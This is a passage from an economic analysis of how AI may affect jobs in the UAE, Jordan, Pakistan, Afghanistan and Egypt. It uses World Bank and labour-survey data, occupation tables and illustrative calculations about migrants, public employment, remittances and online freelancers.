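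The UAE ranks lower in use of Claude. According to Anthropic, the seven countries with the most use per person in February 2026 were Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia. This is compatible with Microsoft's ranking because Microsoft estimates how many people use any AI tool, whereas Anthropic counts conversations with Claude. A country where nearly everyone uses a chatbot occasionally can therefore come first on Microsoft's list and eighth or lower on Anthropic's.

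The UAE is still among the heavier users of AI on all of these measures. The Stanford figure is also well above what the country's income would predict. Adoption in most high-income economies is between 25 and 45 percent, and the United States and Denmark use AI less than their incomes would predict. Something other than wealth is probably raising AI use in the UAE, possibly including government policy and a young, mostly migrant population that works in several languages.

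Surveys of employees are less reliable for this purpose. Khan reported that more than 80 percent of employees in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, China and Nigeria use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58 percent worldwide. Most people in Nigeria and India work on farms or in small informal businesses, so the figures for those countries must describe mainly office workers. If pollsters in the UAE also reached few builders and domestic workers, the UAE figure applies only to office workers.

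The Bank warned that Claude users may be more educated than the wider population and do more knowledge-intensive work, which could overstate the gains. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, about 30 percent had computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US employees. Managers made up 23 percent, compared with 7 percent, and physical occupations were under-represented. The gap between users and workers overall is probably larger in the UAE, where more of the workforce does manual work than in the United States.

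The Claude sample also leaves out everything people in the UAE do with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or local models. It appears to exclude business software that calls Claude automatically through a programming interface, which Anthropic samples separately. In November 2025, 74 percent of that traffic was for work, and about three-quarters of it delegated the task to Claude rather than working through it together. Office and administrative tasks made up 15 percent of the traffic, compared with 8 percent of chatbot use. A company is more likely to replace invoice clerks with automated software than by having someone chat with Claude, so the Bank's data are weakest on the kind of use that could eliminate clerks' jobs.

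The two errors work in opposite directions but may not cancel out. The data support a narrower claim, that people in the UAE use Claude for a wider range of tasks than people elsewhere in the region. They are poor evidence about work in kitchens and salons. The UAE's closeness to Germany and the UK is measured through only one chatbot, and it could look quite different if that chatbot's market share changed by a percentage point.

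### Who would bear the loss

Foreigners hold more than 90 percent of private-sector jobs in the UAE, and citizens make up only about 12 percent of residents, according to TRENDS MENA's *Jobs for Emiratis*. If AI replaces office staff in private firms, most of the people who lose their jobs will be migrants. They will mostly be bookkeepers, call-centre agents and secretaries, rather than the construction workers outsiders tend to associate with Gulf migration.

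For most migrants, the right to live in the UAE depends on their job. If they lose it, they have a limited period to find another employer or leave. Office workers often earn enough to bring their families, and they usually sponsor the residence permits of their spouses and children. If they lose their jobs, their children may therefore have to leave school in the UAE.

The UAE has a compulsory unemployment insurance scheme, set up by Federal Decree-Law No. 13 of 2022. It began in January 2023 and covers citizens and foreigners in the private sector and the federal government. People who have contributed for at least a year can receive 60 percent of their basic salary for up to three months. The scheme excludes domestic workers, though AI threatens few of their jobs. The payments may be enough for an accountant who moves to another firm in Dubai, but they are little help to someone whose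 occupation is shrinking across the city.

Many migrants in the UAE support relatives in India, Pakistan, the Philippines or Egypt, who would lose income if the migrants lost their jobs and stopped sending money. A family in Karachi could therefore become poorer because of AI, even though Pakistan is near the bottom of the Bank's ranking.

The UAE's unemployment rate might barely reflect job losses from AI, because workers who lose their jobs may leave the country. Suppose three people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, and five clerks then lose their jobs to AI. If the clerks stay and look for work, unemployment rises from 3 percent to 8 percent. If they leave the country, three of the remaining 95 people are unemployed, or 3.2 percent. Counts of employment and of work permits by occupation would show the loss much better.

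Emirati citizens, by contrast, can stay in the UAE even if they lose their jobs, and most of those who work are employed by the state. Much government work is administrative, and AI can do as much of it as it can of similar work in a bank. But ministries don't have to compete on price, and the government uses public jobs partly to share the country's wealth with citizens, so it could keep clerks employed even after automating their tasks.

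The government also aims for Emiratis to make up 10 percent of the private workforce by 2026. In practice, the quota applies to skilled jobs in companies with at least 50 employees. This gives employers a reason to dismiss foreigners first, since losing Emirati staff could put them below the quota.

AI could help a company meet the target without hiring anyone. A firm with 200 skilled employees needs 20 Emiratis, so one with only 15 is five short. If AI allowed it to dismiss 50 foreigners, it would have 150 skilled employees and need only 15 Emiratis, the number it already has.

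The quota protects the next generation less. Private firms would normally start young Emiratis in junior office jobs, which contain much of the routine work that AI does well. If employers stop creating those jobs, the policy loses its easiest way to bring Emiratis into private employment just as the 2026 deadline arrives.

### What the government and employers have done

UAE policy has concentrated on getting people to use AI. The country appointed the world's first minister of state for AI in 2017. Its current strategy runs to 2031 and covers government services, healthcare, energy, logistics and finance. In 2025–26, government schools began teaching AI as a subject from kindergarten to the final year. Ata also described chief AI officers in government, a federal AI authority, training in AI literacy and residency for AI specialists.

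The offer of residency may give a migrant machine-learning engineer a more secure right to stay, while a migrant clerk in the same office may have to leave because the engineer has automated the clerk's work. Training clerks before they lose their jobs could narrow this difference, but many employers can recruit someone with the new skills from abroad more quickly than they can retrain a current employee.

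The private sector's response is visible mainly in adoption and hiring. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the UAE rose from 59.4 percent to 64 percent and then to 70.1 percent in about a year. Microsoft credits early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use for the lead of countries such as the UAE, though it sells AI tools and so has an interest in that explanation. In the job advertisements they studied, Dawoud and Habashy found employers looking for what they call hybrid professionals, people whose jobs combine their existing expertise with work done through AI.

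Ministers have talked more about output than employment. In October 2026 Abdullah bin Touq Al Marri, the economy minister, told CNN he hoped the growth expected in 2027 would go into logistics, AI, robotics and productivity, as Gulf News' *World Bank sees UAE growth accelerating as Gulf economies recover* (2026) reported. He did not say whether he expected higher productivity to come from the same staff producing more or from fewer staff producing the same amount.

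Public opinion gives the government little reason to change course. In a survey by the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, about 66 percent of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa expected AI to create more good jobs than it destroys, according to The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026). Even if AI creates more jobs than it destroys in the UAE, many of today's office workers could be worse off, because employers can fill the new jobs with new migrants.

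## Jordan: a middle-income country with high exposure

Jordan most likely ranks beside the UAE because few of its workers farm and many have office, teaching or government jobs. Jordan is also close to the line between lower-middle and upper-middle income, and Gmyrek and colleagues put it in the upper-middle group in their March paper. Among the ten MENAAP economies in that paper, only the UAE is in a higher income group and only Iraq is in the same group as Jordan, so income alone would put Jordan second or third.

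### What Jordanian workers do

The table combines two studies that use the Jordan Labour Market Panel Survey, run by the national Department of Statistics and the Economic Research Forum. *Jordan's employment and unemployment* (Al-Masaeid, 2026) uses the 2025 round, which covered 42,050 people, to calculate how many people work in each occupation group. *How Exposed Are Workers in MENA to AI* (AlAzzawi and Hlasny, 2026) matches the 2016 round to the ILO's exposure index.

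| Occupation group | Share of employment, 2025 | Average exposure score, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 0.4% | 0.37 |
| Professionals | 25.8% | 0.35 |
| Technicians | 7.0% | 0.40 |
| Clerks | 7.2% | 0.57 |
| Service and sales workers | 26.1% | 0.28 |
| Skilled farm workers | 2.8% | 0.18 |
| Craft workers | 12.6% | 0.15 |
| Machine operators and drivers | 9.0% | 0.25 |
| Elementary occupations | 9.2% | 0.24 |

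The first four groups make up 40 percent of employment. Farming, counted as an industry, provides only about 4 percent of jobs.

A mix like this can bring a country's share of jobs at risk close to the Bank's ceiling of about 10 percent. Suppose AI could do most of the work of four in five clerks and one in ten professionals and technicians (these fractions are invented). Clerks would then add 5.8 percentage points and the other two groups 3.3, for a total of about 9 percent. If a quarter of Jordanian workers farmed and every other occupation shrank in proportion, the total would be about 7 percent.

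Government work contributes less to Jordan's high exposure than its size suggests. Public administration and defence employ 23 percent of workers, but their average exposure score in 2016 was 0.271, slightly below the 0.286 average for all Jordanian jobs. Soldiers and police officers probably lower the average for this sector. Education, with 11 percent of workers, scored the same as the national average. The highest scores were in finance (0.468) and information and communication (0.453).

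Jordanians with jobs are also better educated than those without. The participation and unemployment rates in Al-Masaeid imply that about 45 percent of working-age people with a university degree have a job, compared with 26 percent of those who stopped at secondary school. Since graduates enter similar occupations in rich and poor countries, a workforce with many graduates will look more exposed than the country's income would suggest.

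### Testing the explanation against Egypt

AlAzzawi and Hlasny applied the same scores to Egypt and Tunisia, so the national averages differ only because of the occupation mix.

| Country and survey year | Average ILO exposure score | Complementarity (θ) | Exposure adjusted for complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2016 | 0.286 | 0.582 | 4.37 |
| Egypt, 2023 | 0.271 | 0.568 | 4.41 |
| Tunisia, 2023 | 0.265 | 0.565 | 4.38 |

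Jordan ranks first on the ILO index. Its average is only slightly higher than Egypt's, but a much larger share of its workers are in the most exposed jobs, which matter most for substitution risk. About 25 percent of Jordanian workers were in occupations above the index's 80th percentile, compared with less than 10 percent of Egyptian workers. Jordan's lead may have grown since 2016. If each occupation group kept its 2016 score, the 2025 occupation shares would raise Jordan's average to about 0.30.

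The last column reverses the order, with Egypt first and Jordan last. It starts from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and lowers the score of jobs in which AI is more likely to assist the worker:

adjusted exposure = exposure × [1 − (θ − θₘᵢₙ)]

Here θ is a complementarity score between 0 and 1, and θₘᵢₙ is the lowest score of any occupation. The score averages six features of a job, including how much responsibility it carries, how serious mistakes would be and how much skill it needs. Surgeons score highest, at 0.781. Jordan's average θ is higher than Egypt's, so the formula reduces Jordan's exposure by more.

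AlAzzawi and Hlasny found the same pattern when they sorted jobs into groups. Most of Jordan's highly exposed jobs also had high complementarity. In Egypt, 25 percent of all employment was in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, where AI is more likely to replace workers.

Jordan's occupation mix therefore accounts for its high exposure. It may also give Jordan a higher substitution risk than Egypt, but that depends on the index used, and the published data are not enough to confirm it. The Bank probably used the ILO's index, which does put Jordan's risk above Egypt's, but the March paper's figure for Jordan was partly imputed. The ILO's *Navigating the digital and artificial intelligence revolution in Arab labour markets* (2025) also predicted smaller effects outside the Gulf, which is hard to reconcile with Jordan's place alongside the UAE.

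Earlier rounds of Jordan's panel survey recorded occupations with four-digit codes, the level of detail the ILO index requires. If the 2025 round did the same, economists should be able to calculate Jordan's share more accurately, without using another country's data.

### The people the percentage leaves out

Substitution risk is measured as a share of jobs, and Jordan has few jobs for its population. In the 2025 panel survey, only 30 percent of people aged 15 to 64 were employed, including 49 percent of men and 10 percent of women. If 10 percent of jobs were at risk, 3 percent of working-age people would hold one of them. At the global average employment rate of 58 percent, almost 6 percent would.

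Participation, the share of people working or looking for work, was 37 percent in the panel survey (59 percent for men and 15 percent for women). Unemployment was 21 percent (17 percent for men and 36 percent for women).

The official labour force survey gives more recent rates. It samples 16,560 households and asks whether people looked for work in the previous four weeks, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan's Q3 unemployment rate eases to 16.2%*. Jordan News' *Jordanian Unemployment Rate Falls to 21% in Q2 2026* (2026) reported unemployment of 16.1 percent among all residents and 21.0 percent among Jordanian citizens in the second quarter of 2026. Trading Economics' *Unemployment Rate* put the official labour force participation rate at 33.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

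Women hold only 16 percent of Jordan's jobs, which probably lowers the national share of jobs at risk. More than half of employed women are professionals and 9 percent are clerks, compared with 21 percent and 7 percent of employed men. With the invented fractions used earlier, 13.5 percent of women's jobs and 8.2 percent of men's would be at risk. If women held 40 percent of all jobs and did the same kinds of work as now, the national share would rise from 9 to about 10 percent. In the March paper, women in upper-middle-income countries also face more automation risk than men, at 10 percent of workers compared with 6 percent.

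But women who join the workforce may not do the same work as those already in it. Between 5 and 8 percent of women with a secondary education or less participate in the labour force, compared with 39 percent of women with a university degree. If many of the less educated women found jobs in workshops or as cleaners, the share of jobs at risk would fall.

The panel survey includes refugees and other foreigners, but it may miss many of them. Jordanians make up 91 percent of its weighted sample and Syrians about 6 percent. But the official unemployment rate is 21.0 percent among citizens and 16.1 percent among all residents, so foreigners must make up at least 23 percent of the labour force, and more if any of them are unemployed. If the workers the survey misses mostly farm, build or clean, its occupation figures overstate the share of jobs at risk.

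The survey also covers informal workers. AlAzzawi and Hlasny counted people as formal if they had a contract or social insurance, and their averages imply that a little over two-fifths of Jordanian workers had neither in 2016. Informal workers had an average exposure score of 0.260, compared with 0.306 for formal workers, so an estimate based only on registered employees would overstate Jordan's exposure.

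### Secure jobs and fewer openings

The government employs 37 percent of the workers in the panel survey. Al-Masaeid also cites an ILO figure of 22 percent for Jordan, without explaining the difference. Even by the ILO's figures, the government employs a larger share of workers in Jordan than in Egypt (16 percent) or Morocco (8 percent).

Typical monthly pay is 521 dinars in government and 423 in private firms. Public jobs are also more secure, so many people wait for one instead of taking private work. Qualified women often prefer public jobs for their stability, according to Jordan News' account of the World Bank's October 2025 update.

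Job security protects people who already have government posts, but it does little for those still waiting for one. A ministry that cannot easily dismiss its clerks can still leave posts empty when people retire. If it had 1,000 clerks and replaced none of the 4 percent who left each year, it would have about 815 after five years without dismissing anyone. The Bank's percentage would include the clerks as at risk, although the loss would fall on graduates who would otherwise have been hired.

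Jordan already has many such graduates. Unemployment is 36 percent among women with a university degree and 13 percent among men with one. Among all citizens, unemployment is 43 percent at ages 20 to 24 and 27 percent at ages 25 to 29. About 27 percent of unemployed people have been out of work for five years or more, so a few years of reduced hiring could do lasting damage.

AI could also make it harder to bring more women into work. In its 2025 update, the Bank estimated that higher female participation could raise GDP per person by up to 30 percent in some countries. Employed women in Jordan had an average exposure score of 0.322 in 2016, compared with 0.280 for men, so AI may reduce openings in the occupations that educated women tend to enter.

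Recruitment of young people had not collapsed by the end of 2025. *Jordan Sees Record Job Creation for Jordanians in 2025, Unemployment Rate Falls* (Jordan News, 2026) reports that net job creation for Jordanians reached a record 87,617 that year. In the second half of the year, people in their twenties took 78.8 percent of the net new jobs, and private firms created 73.1 percent. But if Jordanians took about 91 percent of the new jobs, as the newspaper reported, the total including those taken by foreigners was about 96,000, almost the same as Al-Masaeid gives for 2024.

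These totals cannot show whether AI has affected hiring, because an increase in jobs in shops and factories could hide a fall in junior office jobs.

### Technology firms and government plans

AI could affect Jordan's software companies, call centres and outsourcing firms earlier than most employers, but it is hard to establish how many people they employ. Al-Masaeid's breakdown by industry has no separate category for them. They probably fall under "other services", which provides 14 percent of jobs but must also include banks and law offices, so their own share is probably much smaller.

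The evidence shows that these firms are exposed to AI, but Jordan's published employment totals are too broad to show whether they are hiring fewer people. Information and communication had the second-highest exposure score of any Jordanian industry in 2016. AlAzzawi and Hlasny also cite a 2025 study by Cucio and Hennig, which found that outsourcing jobs in the Philippines were vulnerable to displacement by AI. Jobs at Jordanian firms that answer customers' calls or process documents for foreign clients could be vulnerable too.

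The government wants more digital work. Its Economic Modernisation Vision aims to bring more than a million young Jordanians into the workforce by 2033. The Youth, Technology and Jobs project, for which the World Bank has disbursed $85.82 million, supports part of this effort. Jordan News reported that more than 402,000 students have studied the project's digital skills curricula and that the project has attracted $15.95 million in private investment.

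Digital skills may help graduates find work, but they also prepare students for some of the occupations in which AI is most capable. The same project has helped put about 200 government services online, which have handled 52.9 million transactions. When people apply for a permit online, the ministry needs fewer clerks to copy forms, even without AI, and the digital records make the remaining clerks' checks easier to automate.

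## Afghanistan and Pakistan: why few jobs are counted as at risk

Clerks hold 1.8 percent of the jobs in Pakistan, compared with 7.2 percent in Jordan. Professionals hold 6.1 percent in Pakistan and 25.8 percent in Jordan. These two gaps are large enough to explain why Pakistan ranks near the bottom of the World Bank's list. Afghanistan probably ranks there for the same reason, but its data are much weaker.

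The Bank's range for the region starts at about 0 percent. BolNews reported that Afghanistan and Pakistan have the lowest shares but gave no figure for either. If "about 0 percent" is meant literally, the share in at least one of them should be close to zero. Pakistan's share is unlikely to be that low, because the country has well over a million clerks.

### What Pakistanis do for a living

The figures below come from the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *Percentage Distribution of Employed Persons 10 Years of Age and Over*, a table from the 2024–25 Labour Force Survey. The last three columns are recalculated as shares of each group's own employment.

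| Occupation group | All workers | Men | Women | Towns and cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 2.3% | 3% | under 1% | 4% |
| Professionals | 6.1% | 5% | 11% | 8% |
| Technicians | 4.4% | 5% | 3% | 7% |
| Clerks | 1.8% | 2% | under 1% | 3% |
| Service and sales workers | 17.2% | 21% | 3% | 26% |
| Skilled farm workers | 27.9% | 20% | 55% | 8% |
| Craft workers | 13.7% | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Machine operators and drivers | 8.3% | 11% | under 1% | 10% |
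| Elementary occupations | 18.3% | 20% | 12% | 15% |

Farming, crafts, machine work and elementary jobs such as portering and cleaning make up 68 percent of employment, compared with 34 percent in Jordan.

The invented fractions used earlier for Jordan give a rough idea of Pakistan's share. If AI could do most of the work of four in five clerks and one in ten professionals and technicians, the calculation would be:

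0.8 × 1.8 + 0.1 × (6.1 + 4.4) = 2.5 percent

The same fractions gave about 9 percent for Jordan. Doubling the fraction for professionals and technicians would raise Pakistan's share only to 3.5 percent, still below the 4.5 percent average for low- and middle-income countries in the Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *AI may not take away many jobs in countries like India*, the Bank attributes that low average to economies that are "still agrarian and reliant on small enterprises".

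Pakistan has good recent data. For its *Labour Force Survey 2024-25* (2025), the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics visited 53,974 households in the four provinces between July 2024 and June 2025. But the March paper by Gmyrek and colleagues used a survey from 2020, and the Bank may have used the same survey again in October. The country has moved away from farming since then. The News' *Unemployment rate up from 6.3pc in 2020-21 to 7.1pc in 2024-25* reported that skilled farm workers fell from 33.2 to 30.2 percent of employment between the two surveys, while every other group except managers grew. Those figures use an older definition that includes subsistence farmers. An estimate based on the 2020 data would therefore be slightly too low.

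Khaleej Times reported that the Bank does not see the low shares of at-risk jobs as a sign that the two countries are better prepared for AI. A Pakistani wheat farmer's job is not counted as at risk because software cannot harvest wheat, and that would be true whether or not the government had an AI strategy.

The task adjustment makes poorer countries look even less exposed. Press accounts of the October update give no adjusted figure for Afghanistan or Pakistan, but the effect on Pakistan's percentage would be small. If clerks spent so much time on paperwork and errands that AI could do most of the work of only two in five of them, Pakistan's estimate would fall from 2.5 percent to about 1.8 percent.

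### Who holds the exposed jobs in Pakistan

Pakistan's national average combines a large rural workforce that AI hardly affects with a small urban one that is more like Jordan's. With the same invented fractions, 1.5 percent of rural jobs and 4.1 percent of urban jobs would be at risk. In the towns and cities of Sindh, which include Karachi, the share would be 5.3 percent, roughly half the Bank's upper limit for the whole region.

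Income does not explain all the differences within Pakistan. Clerks make up 2.1 percent of workers in Balochistan, the poorest province, and 1.4 percent in Punjab. Government may account for more of the salaried work in Balochistan, while craft workers' share of employment is twice as large in Punjab.

Education affects a worker's exposure to AI more than location does. BolNews reported that Pakistan's graduates have relatively high exposure because they work mainly in cognitive occupations. Exposure among graduates varies little between rich and poor countries, so a graduate in Lahore probably has about the same exposure as one in Warsaw. About 75,000 people graduate in information technology in Pakistan each year, and most of the jobs they trained for are exposed.

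Women are less exposed than men. The Bank attributes this to their concentration in crafts, elementary jobs and farming, which together employ 81 percent of working women and 54 percent of working men. In the 2024–25 survey, farming alone appears to account for the difference, since crafts employ about the same share of each sex and elementary jobs employ a larger share of men.

The low average for women also covers very different jobs in rural and urban areas. In rural areas, 62 percent of employed women are skilled farm workers, many of whom work unpaid on family land. In urban areas, nearly a quarter of employed women are professionals, compared with about 6 percent of men. Most of these women are probably teachers or health workers, whom AI is more likely to assist than replace.

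Women hold about one in twenty clerical jobs in Pakistan, so clerical work has not given them the way into decent employment that Dawn described for poorer countries in general. If AI eliminated every clerical job, the direct losses would fall almost entirely on men. Women would mainly lose the chance to become clerks later.

Clerical jobs are also unusually good by Pakistani standards. About nine in ten clerks work in the formal sector, compared with 19.2 percent of all workers. The figure for clerks follows from another Pakistan Bureau of Statistics table, in which they make up 0.2 percent of informal workers. Clerks hold about 8.5 percent of Pakistan's formal jobs, which is more than their share of all jobs in Jordan.

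Many of these clerks work for the state. Public administration and defence provide less than 4 percent of jobs but employ between a third and a half of all clerks, according to Pakistan Bureau of Statistics figures on occupations within each industry. The World Bank also found that exposed occupations in Pakistan are concentrated in government and public enterprises. As in Jordan, ministries are more likely to stop filling vacancies than to dismiss current staff.

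The Bank's finding about self-employed people is harder to reconcile with the survey. BolNews reported that self-employed workers and employers in Pakistan have relatively high exposure because many have clerical, professional, technology or managerial roles. But clerks are almost always employees. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks together hold 14.6 percent of jobs, while self-employed workers and employers hold 37.4 percent, so most of the second group must do other work.

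Shopkeepers and drivers could partly explain the high exposure of self-employed people. The ILO's index puts sales workers and drivers in its lowest exposed category, which counts towards augmentation. A phone shop owner in Multan would then count as exposed, although AI is more likely to help him with stock and prices than to take over the shop. High exposure may therefore be a poor guide to how many self-employed people could lose their work.

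### A small percentage of a large workforce

Pakistan is so populous that even a low percentage can represent many people. The survey counted 77.2 million people in work, so each percentage point represents 772,000 jobs. The estimates below are illustrative calculations, not World Bank figures.

| Assumption | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1 percent of jobs | 0.8 million |
| Pakistan, 2.5 percent of jobs | 1.9 million |
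| Pakistan, 4.5 percent of jobs | 3.5 million |
| UAE, 10 percent of jobs, if 70 percent of residents work | 0.8 million |
| UAE, 10 percent of jobs, if every resident works | 1.1 million |

On the rough estimate of 2.5 percent, Pakistan would have 1.9 million jobs at risk. The UAE has about 11 million residents, so even if all of them had jobs, at most 1.1 million jobs would be at risk there under the Bank's upper limit. Pakistan would exceed that number if its share were above 1.4 percent.

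The headcount does not make Pakistan more vulnerable than the UAE. Clerical jobs make up a very small share of employment in Pakistan, and the economy depends less on that kind of work. Low pay also gives employers less reason to automate. The average employee earns 39,042 rupees a month, or around $140, so software has to be very cheap to save money. But a government planning help for displaced workers needs to know how many there could be, and Pakistan may rank near the top by number of workers even though it ranks near the bottom by percentage.

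The calculation also leaves out jobs that don't exist yet. The Bank warned in August that countries relying on call centres and back-office work for foreign companies could lose many jobs to AI. Indermit Gill, its chief economist, said AI could close off a promising route into the middle class that includes entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services. Pakistan's share at risk is low partly because it has created relatively few such jobs. If AI prevents it from creating more, the share will stay low even though young Pakistanis will lose opportunities.

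### Afghanistan

Afghanistan's occupation mix is much less certain than Pakistan's. Gmyrek and colleagues partly imputed Afghanistan's figures in their March paper. Farming is the largest source of work, as in Pakistan, and clerical work is rare. In low-income countries as a group, less than 3 percent of jobs are at risk of substitution, so a figure of 1 or 2 percent for Afghanistan would be unsurprising. The data are too weak to show whether Afghanistan or Pakistan has the lower share of jobs at risk.

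The age of the data matters more in Afghanistan because its economy changed abruptly. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the country lost much of the foreign aid that had paid for office jobs in ministries and charities. Millions of Afghans have since returned from Iran and Pakistan, many looking for manual work. An occupation table from before 2021 would probably include too many office workers and so overstate the share of jobs now at risk.

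The definition of employment can affect the estimate as much as the date. Under the newer international standard, people who farm mainly to feed their own households do not count as employed. Pakistan has 2.48 million of them, and leaving them out raises the estimated share of jobs at risk only from 2.4 percent to 2.5. But in a country where a third of workers farmed mainly for their own households, leaving them out would raise it from 2 percent to 3.

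The Taliban's restrictions on women also affect the percentage. The Taliban have barred women from university and from most jobs in government and charities, and girls from secondary school. If an economy has 1,000 workers, 20 of them in jobs that AI could mostly do, and a ban removes five women from those 20 jobs without anyone replacing them, 15 of the remaining 995 jobs are at risk. The share falls from 2 percent to about 1.5 percent, which makes the country look safer from AI even though the decline comes from women losing their jobs.

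The same restrictions reduce what Afghanistan could gain from AI. The Bank recommends small AI for workers like a midwife with a decision aid on her phone, but girls who cannot attend secondary school cannot train as midwives. In many Afghan communities, women need female health workers, so men cannot simply take over the role.

The power cuts and poor internet connections that the Bank sees in fragile economies limit both the risks and the benefits of AI, but probably not equally. Where connections are unreliable, employers have good reason to keep their clerks, and nurses and farmers have little use for AI tools. The Taliban also cut off internet access across Afghanistan for about two days in September 2025.

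Workers in jobs vulnerable to automation are often already online, even in low-income countries, so losses could come fairly quickly, according to Dawn's report on the March study. A bank in Kabul can run a generator and pay for a satellite link, while a village clinic may have neither. Poor infrastructure could therefore hold back the benefits of AI for most Afghans while doing little to protect office workers' jobs.

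Any effect is still at an early stage. In its study of how people use AI, the World Bank found that generative AI has barely begun to spread in low-income countries.

### Income from the Gulf

Pakistan could also lose income if AI affects its workers abroad. The State Bank of Pakistan recorded about $38 billion in remittances in fiscal year 2024–25. This was around 9 percent of GDP, and more than half came from the Gulf states. By comparison, exports of information and communication services, the part of Pakistan's economy that AI most obviously threatens, brought in a record $4.6 billion the following year.

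Most Pakistanis who go to the Gulf work as labourers, drivers or tradesmen, and AI can do little of that work. But remittances also depend on a smaller group of office workers. If one migrant in ten worked in an office, earned three times as much as the others and sent home the same share of pay, these office workers would supply a quarter of the remittances. They can often bring their families to the Gulf, though, so they may send home a smaller share. If they sent half the share that other migrants send, they would supply about 14 percent of the remittances.

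Some economists expect much larger effects. Haq (2026), in *AI, Gulf policy shifts threaten migrant jobs*, reported a warning from a conference in Lahore that AI and new Gulf labour policies could affect up to seven in ten of the jobs migrants traditionally take. This figure is not comparable with the Bank's limit of about 10 percent, because it combines AI with immigration policy and because an affected job may still exist. Since most migrants do manual work, policy probably accounts for most of the seven in ten.

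At the same conference, Nasir Iqbal of the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics argued that current remittances may hide a future decline in jobs abroad. Remittances come from everyone working there, while a fall in demand first affects new recruits. Suppose Pakistan has 100 workers abroad, and each year ten return and ten others replace them. If Gulf employers halve their recruitment, 95 workers remain after a year. Openings have fallen by 50 percent, but remittances by only about 5 percent. Remittances could even rise for a time if returning workers bring their savings home.

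Other speakers disagreed about how fragile this source of income is. Froilan Malit, a specialist in labour migration, described migration from Asia to the Gulf as the most resilient labour migration system in the Global South. Françoise De Bel-Air of the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme said opportunities for skilled professionals were growing while low- and semi-skilled workers faced more restrictions.

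If De Bel-Air is right, migration policy could increase Pakistan's exposure to AI. If Gulf states admit fewer labourers and more accountants and technicians, Pakistani migrants would shift from jobs AI cannot do to jobs it can partly do. They would probably earn more at first, but more of the money they send home would depend on work that AI could take over. Pakistan's share of jobs at risk would not include this exposure, because the jobs are in the Gulf.

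## Online freelancers in Pakistan and Egypt since ChatGPT

Many Pakistanis work from home for foreign clients, and AI already appears to be taking some of that work. The World Bank compared the online freelance skills that AI can most easily replace with those least exposed to it. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the value of jobs in the most replaceable skills has fallen by 9.8 percent relative to the least exposed skills, and the number of new workers entering them has fallen by 12.1 percent. Khaleej Times reported that Pakistan's freelancers are feeling both declines, although the country ranks near the bottom by share of jobs at risk.

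### Why Pakistan and Egypt supply so much of the work

On Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, a client posts a project at a fixed price or an hourly rate. Freelancers bid for it, the two sides negotiate, and the client hires one or more of them, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* Most projects are short, with a clear end product such as a logo or a translated brochure. A client who decides to use AI instead can stop posting projects without having to dismiss anyone. The effects of AI should therefore appear on these platforms before they appear in company payrolls.

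Most of the clients are in rich countries and most of the workers in poorer ones. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found this pattern on Freelancer.com, another large platform, where 28 percent of the freelancers applying for English-language jobs in 2019 came from India.

Pakistan and Egypt are among the top five suppliers of freelancers on the major online platforms across more than 2,700 skill areas. The ranking most likely combines all the areas, since few countries could be in the top five for each one. Their large populations help them in any ranking by total supply.

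Pay in dollars is a strong attraction. A Pakistani who earns $10 an hour makes as much in 14 hours as the country's average employee makes in a month. Formal jobs are also scarce. More than 31 percent of young Pakistanis with degrees are unemployed, according to MHRC's *Skills, Cities and Gender*. Egypt has a similar surplus of graduates, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as regional hubs for exporting services.

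MHRC, a research centre in Lahore, puts the number of Pakistani freelancers at 2.3 million and their revenue at $1.6 billion a year. That averages about $58 a month each, less than half the average employee's pay, so many must freelance part-time or occasionally. The count is uncertain. Yousuf (2025), in *Will AI steal pay cheques of Pakistan's freelancers?*, put it at nearly three million.

In a survey for DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026), Egyptians who do data work online, such as labelling images to train AI, earned an average of $59 a month for 12.3 hours of work a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour. Sixty percent had a science or technical degree, and 83 percent said they did the work mainly out of financial need.

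### What the 9.8 percent measures

Khaleej Times did not name the platform or the exact period behind the Bank's two figures, explain how the Bank ranked skills, or give a margin of error. Freelancer.com is a plausible source because it has advertised work in more than 2,700 skill areas, the same number as in the Bank's ranking of suppliers. But BolNews referred to several platforms when it reported that ranking.

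The comparison looks like a difference-in-differences, the usual method in this field according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Economists measure how much exposed work changed after ChatGPT appeared, then compare that with the change in less exposed work:

relative change = (exposed work after ÷ exposed work before) ÷ (least exposed work after ÷ least exposed work before) − 1

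A relative fall can occur whether the platform is growing or shrinking, as these invented figures show.

| | Before ChatGPT | After, on a growing platform | After, on a shrinking platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most replaceable skills | $100 million | $108.2 million | $81.2 million |
| Least exposed skills | $100 million | $120 million | $90 million |
| All work | $200 million | $228.2 million | $171.2 million |
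| Relative change | | −9.8% | −9.8% |

On the growing platform, freelancers with the most replaceable skills earn more than before, but less than they would if their work had grown as fast as the platform.

Pakistan's export figures are more consistent with growth in freelance work. CW Pakistan, citing State Bank data, reported that freelance exports of computer and information services reached $299 million between January and March 2026, six times their level in the spring of 2023. Some of the increase may be money that freelancers used to keep abroad or bring home through informal channels. The category may also leave out many translators and designers, whose work is among the most exposed to AI.

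The method assumes that both groups of skills would have grown at the same rate without ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison group. The second assumption is doubtful for new workers. If 100 newcomers would have entered each group, but six would-be copywriters learn video editing instead, the exposed group gets 94 newcomers and the comparison group gets 106. The exposed group's intake is then 11 percent lower than the comparison group's, although only 6 percent of its expected newcomers switched.

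"Value of jobs" could mean total spending or the average price of a job. If it means the average price, and the number of jobs also fell, then total spending fell by more than 9.8 percent.

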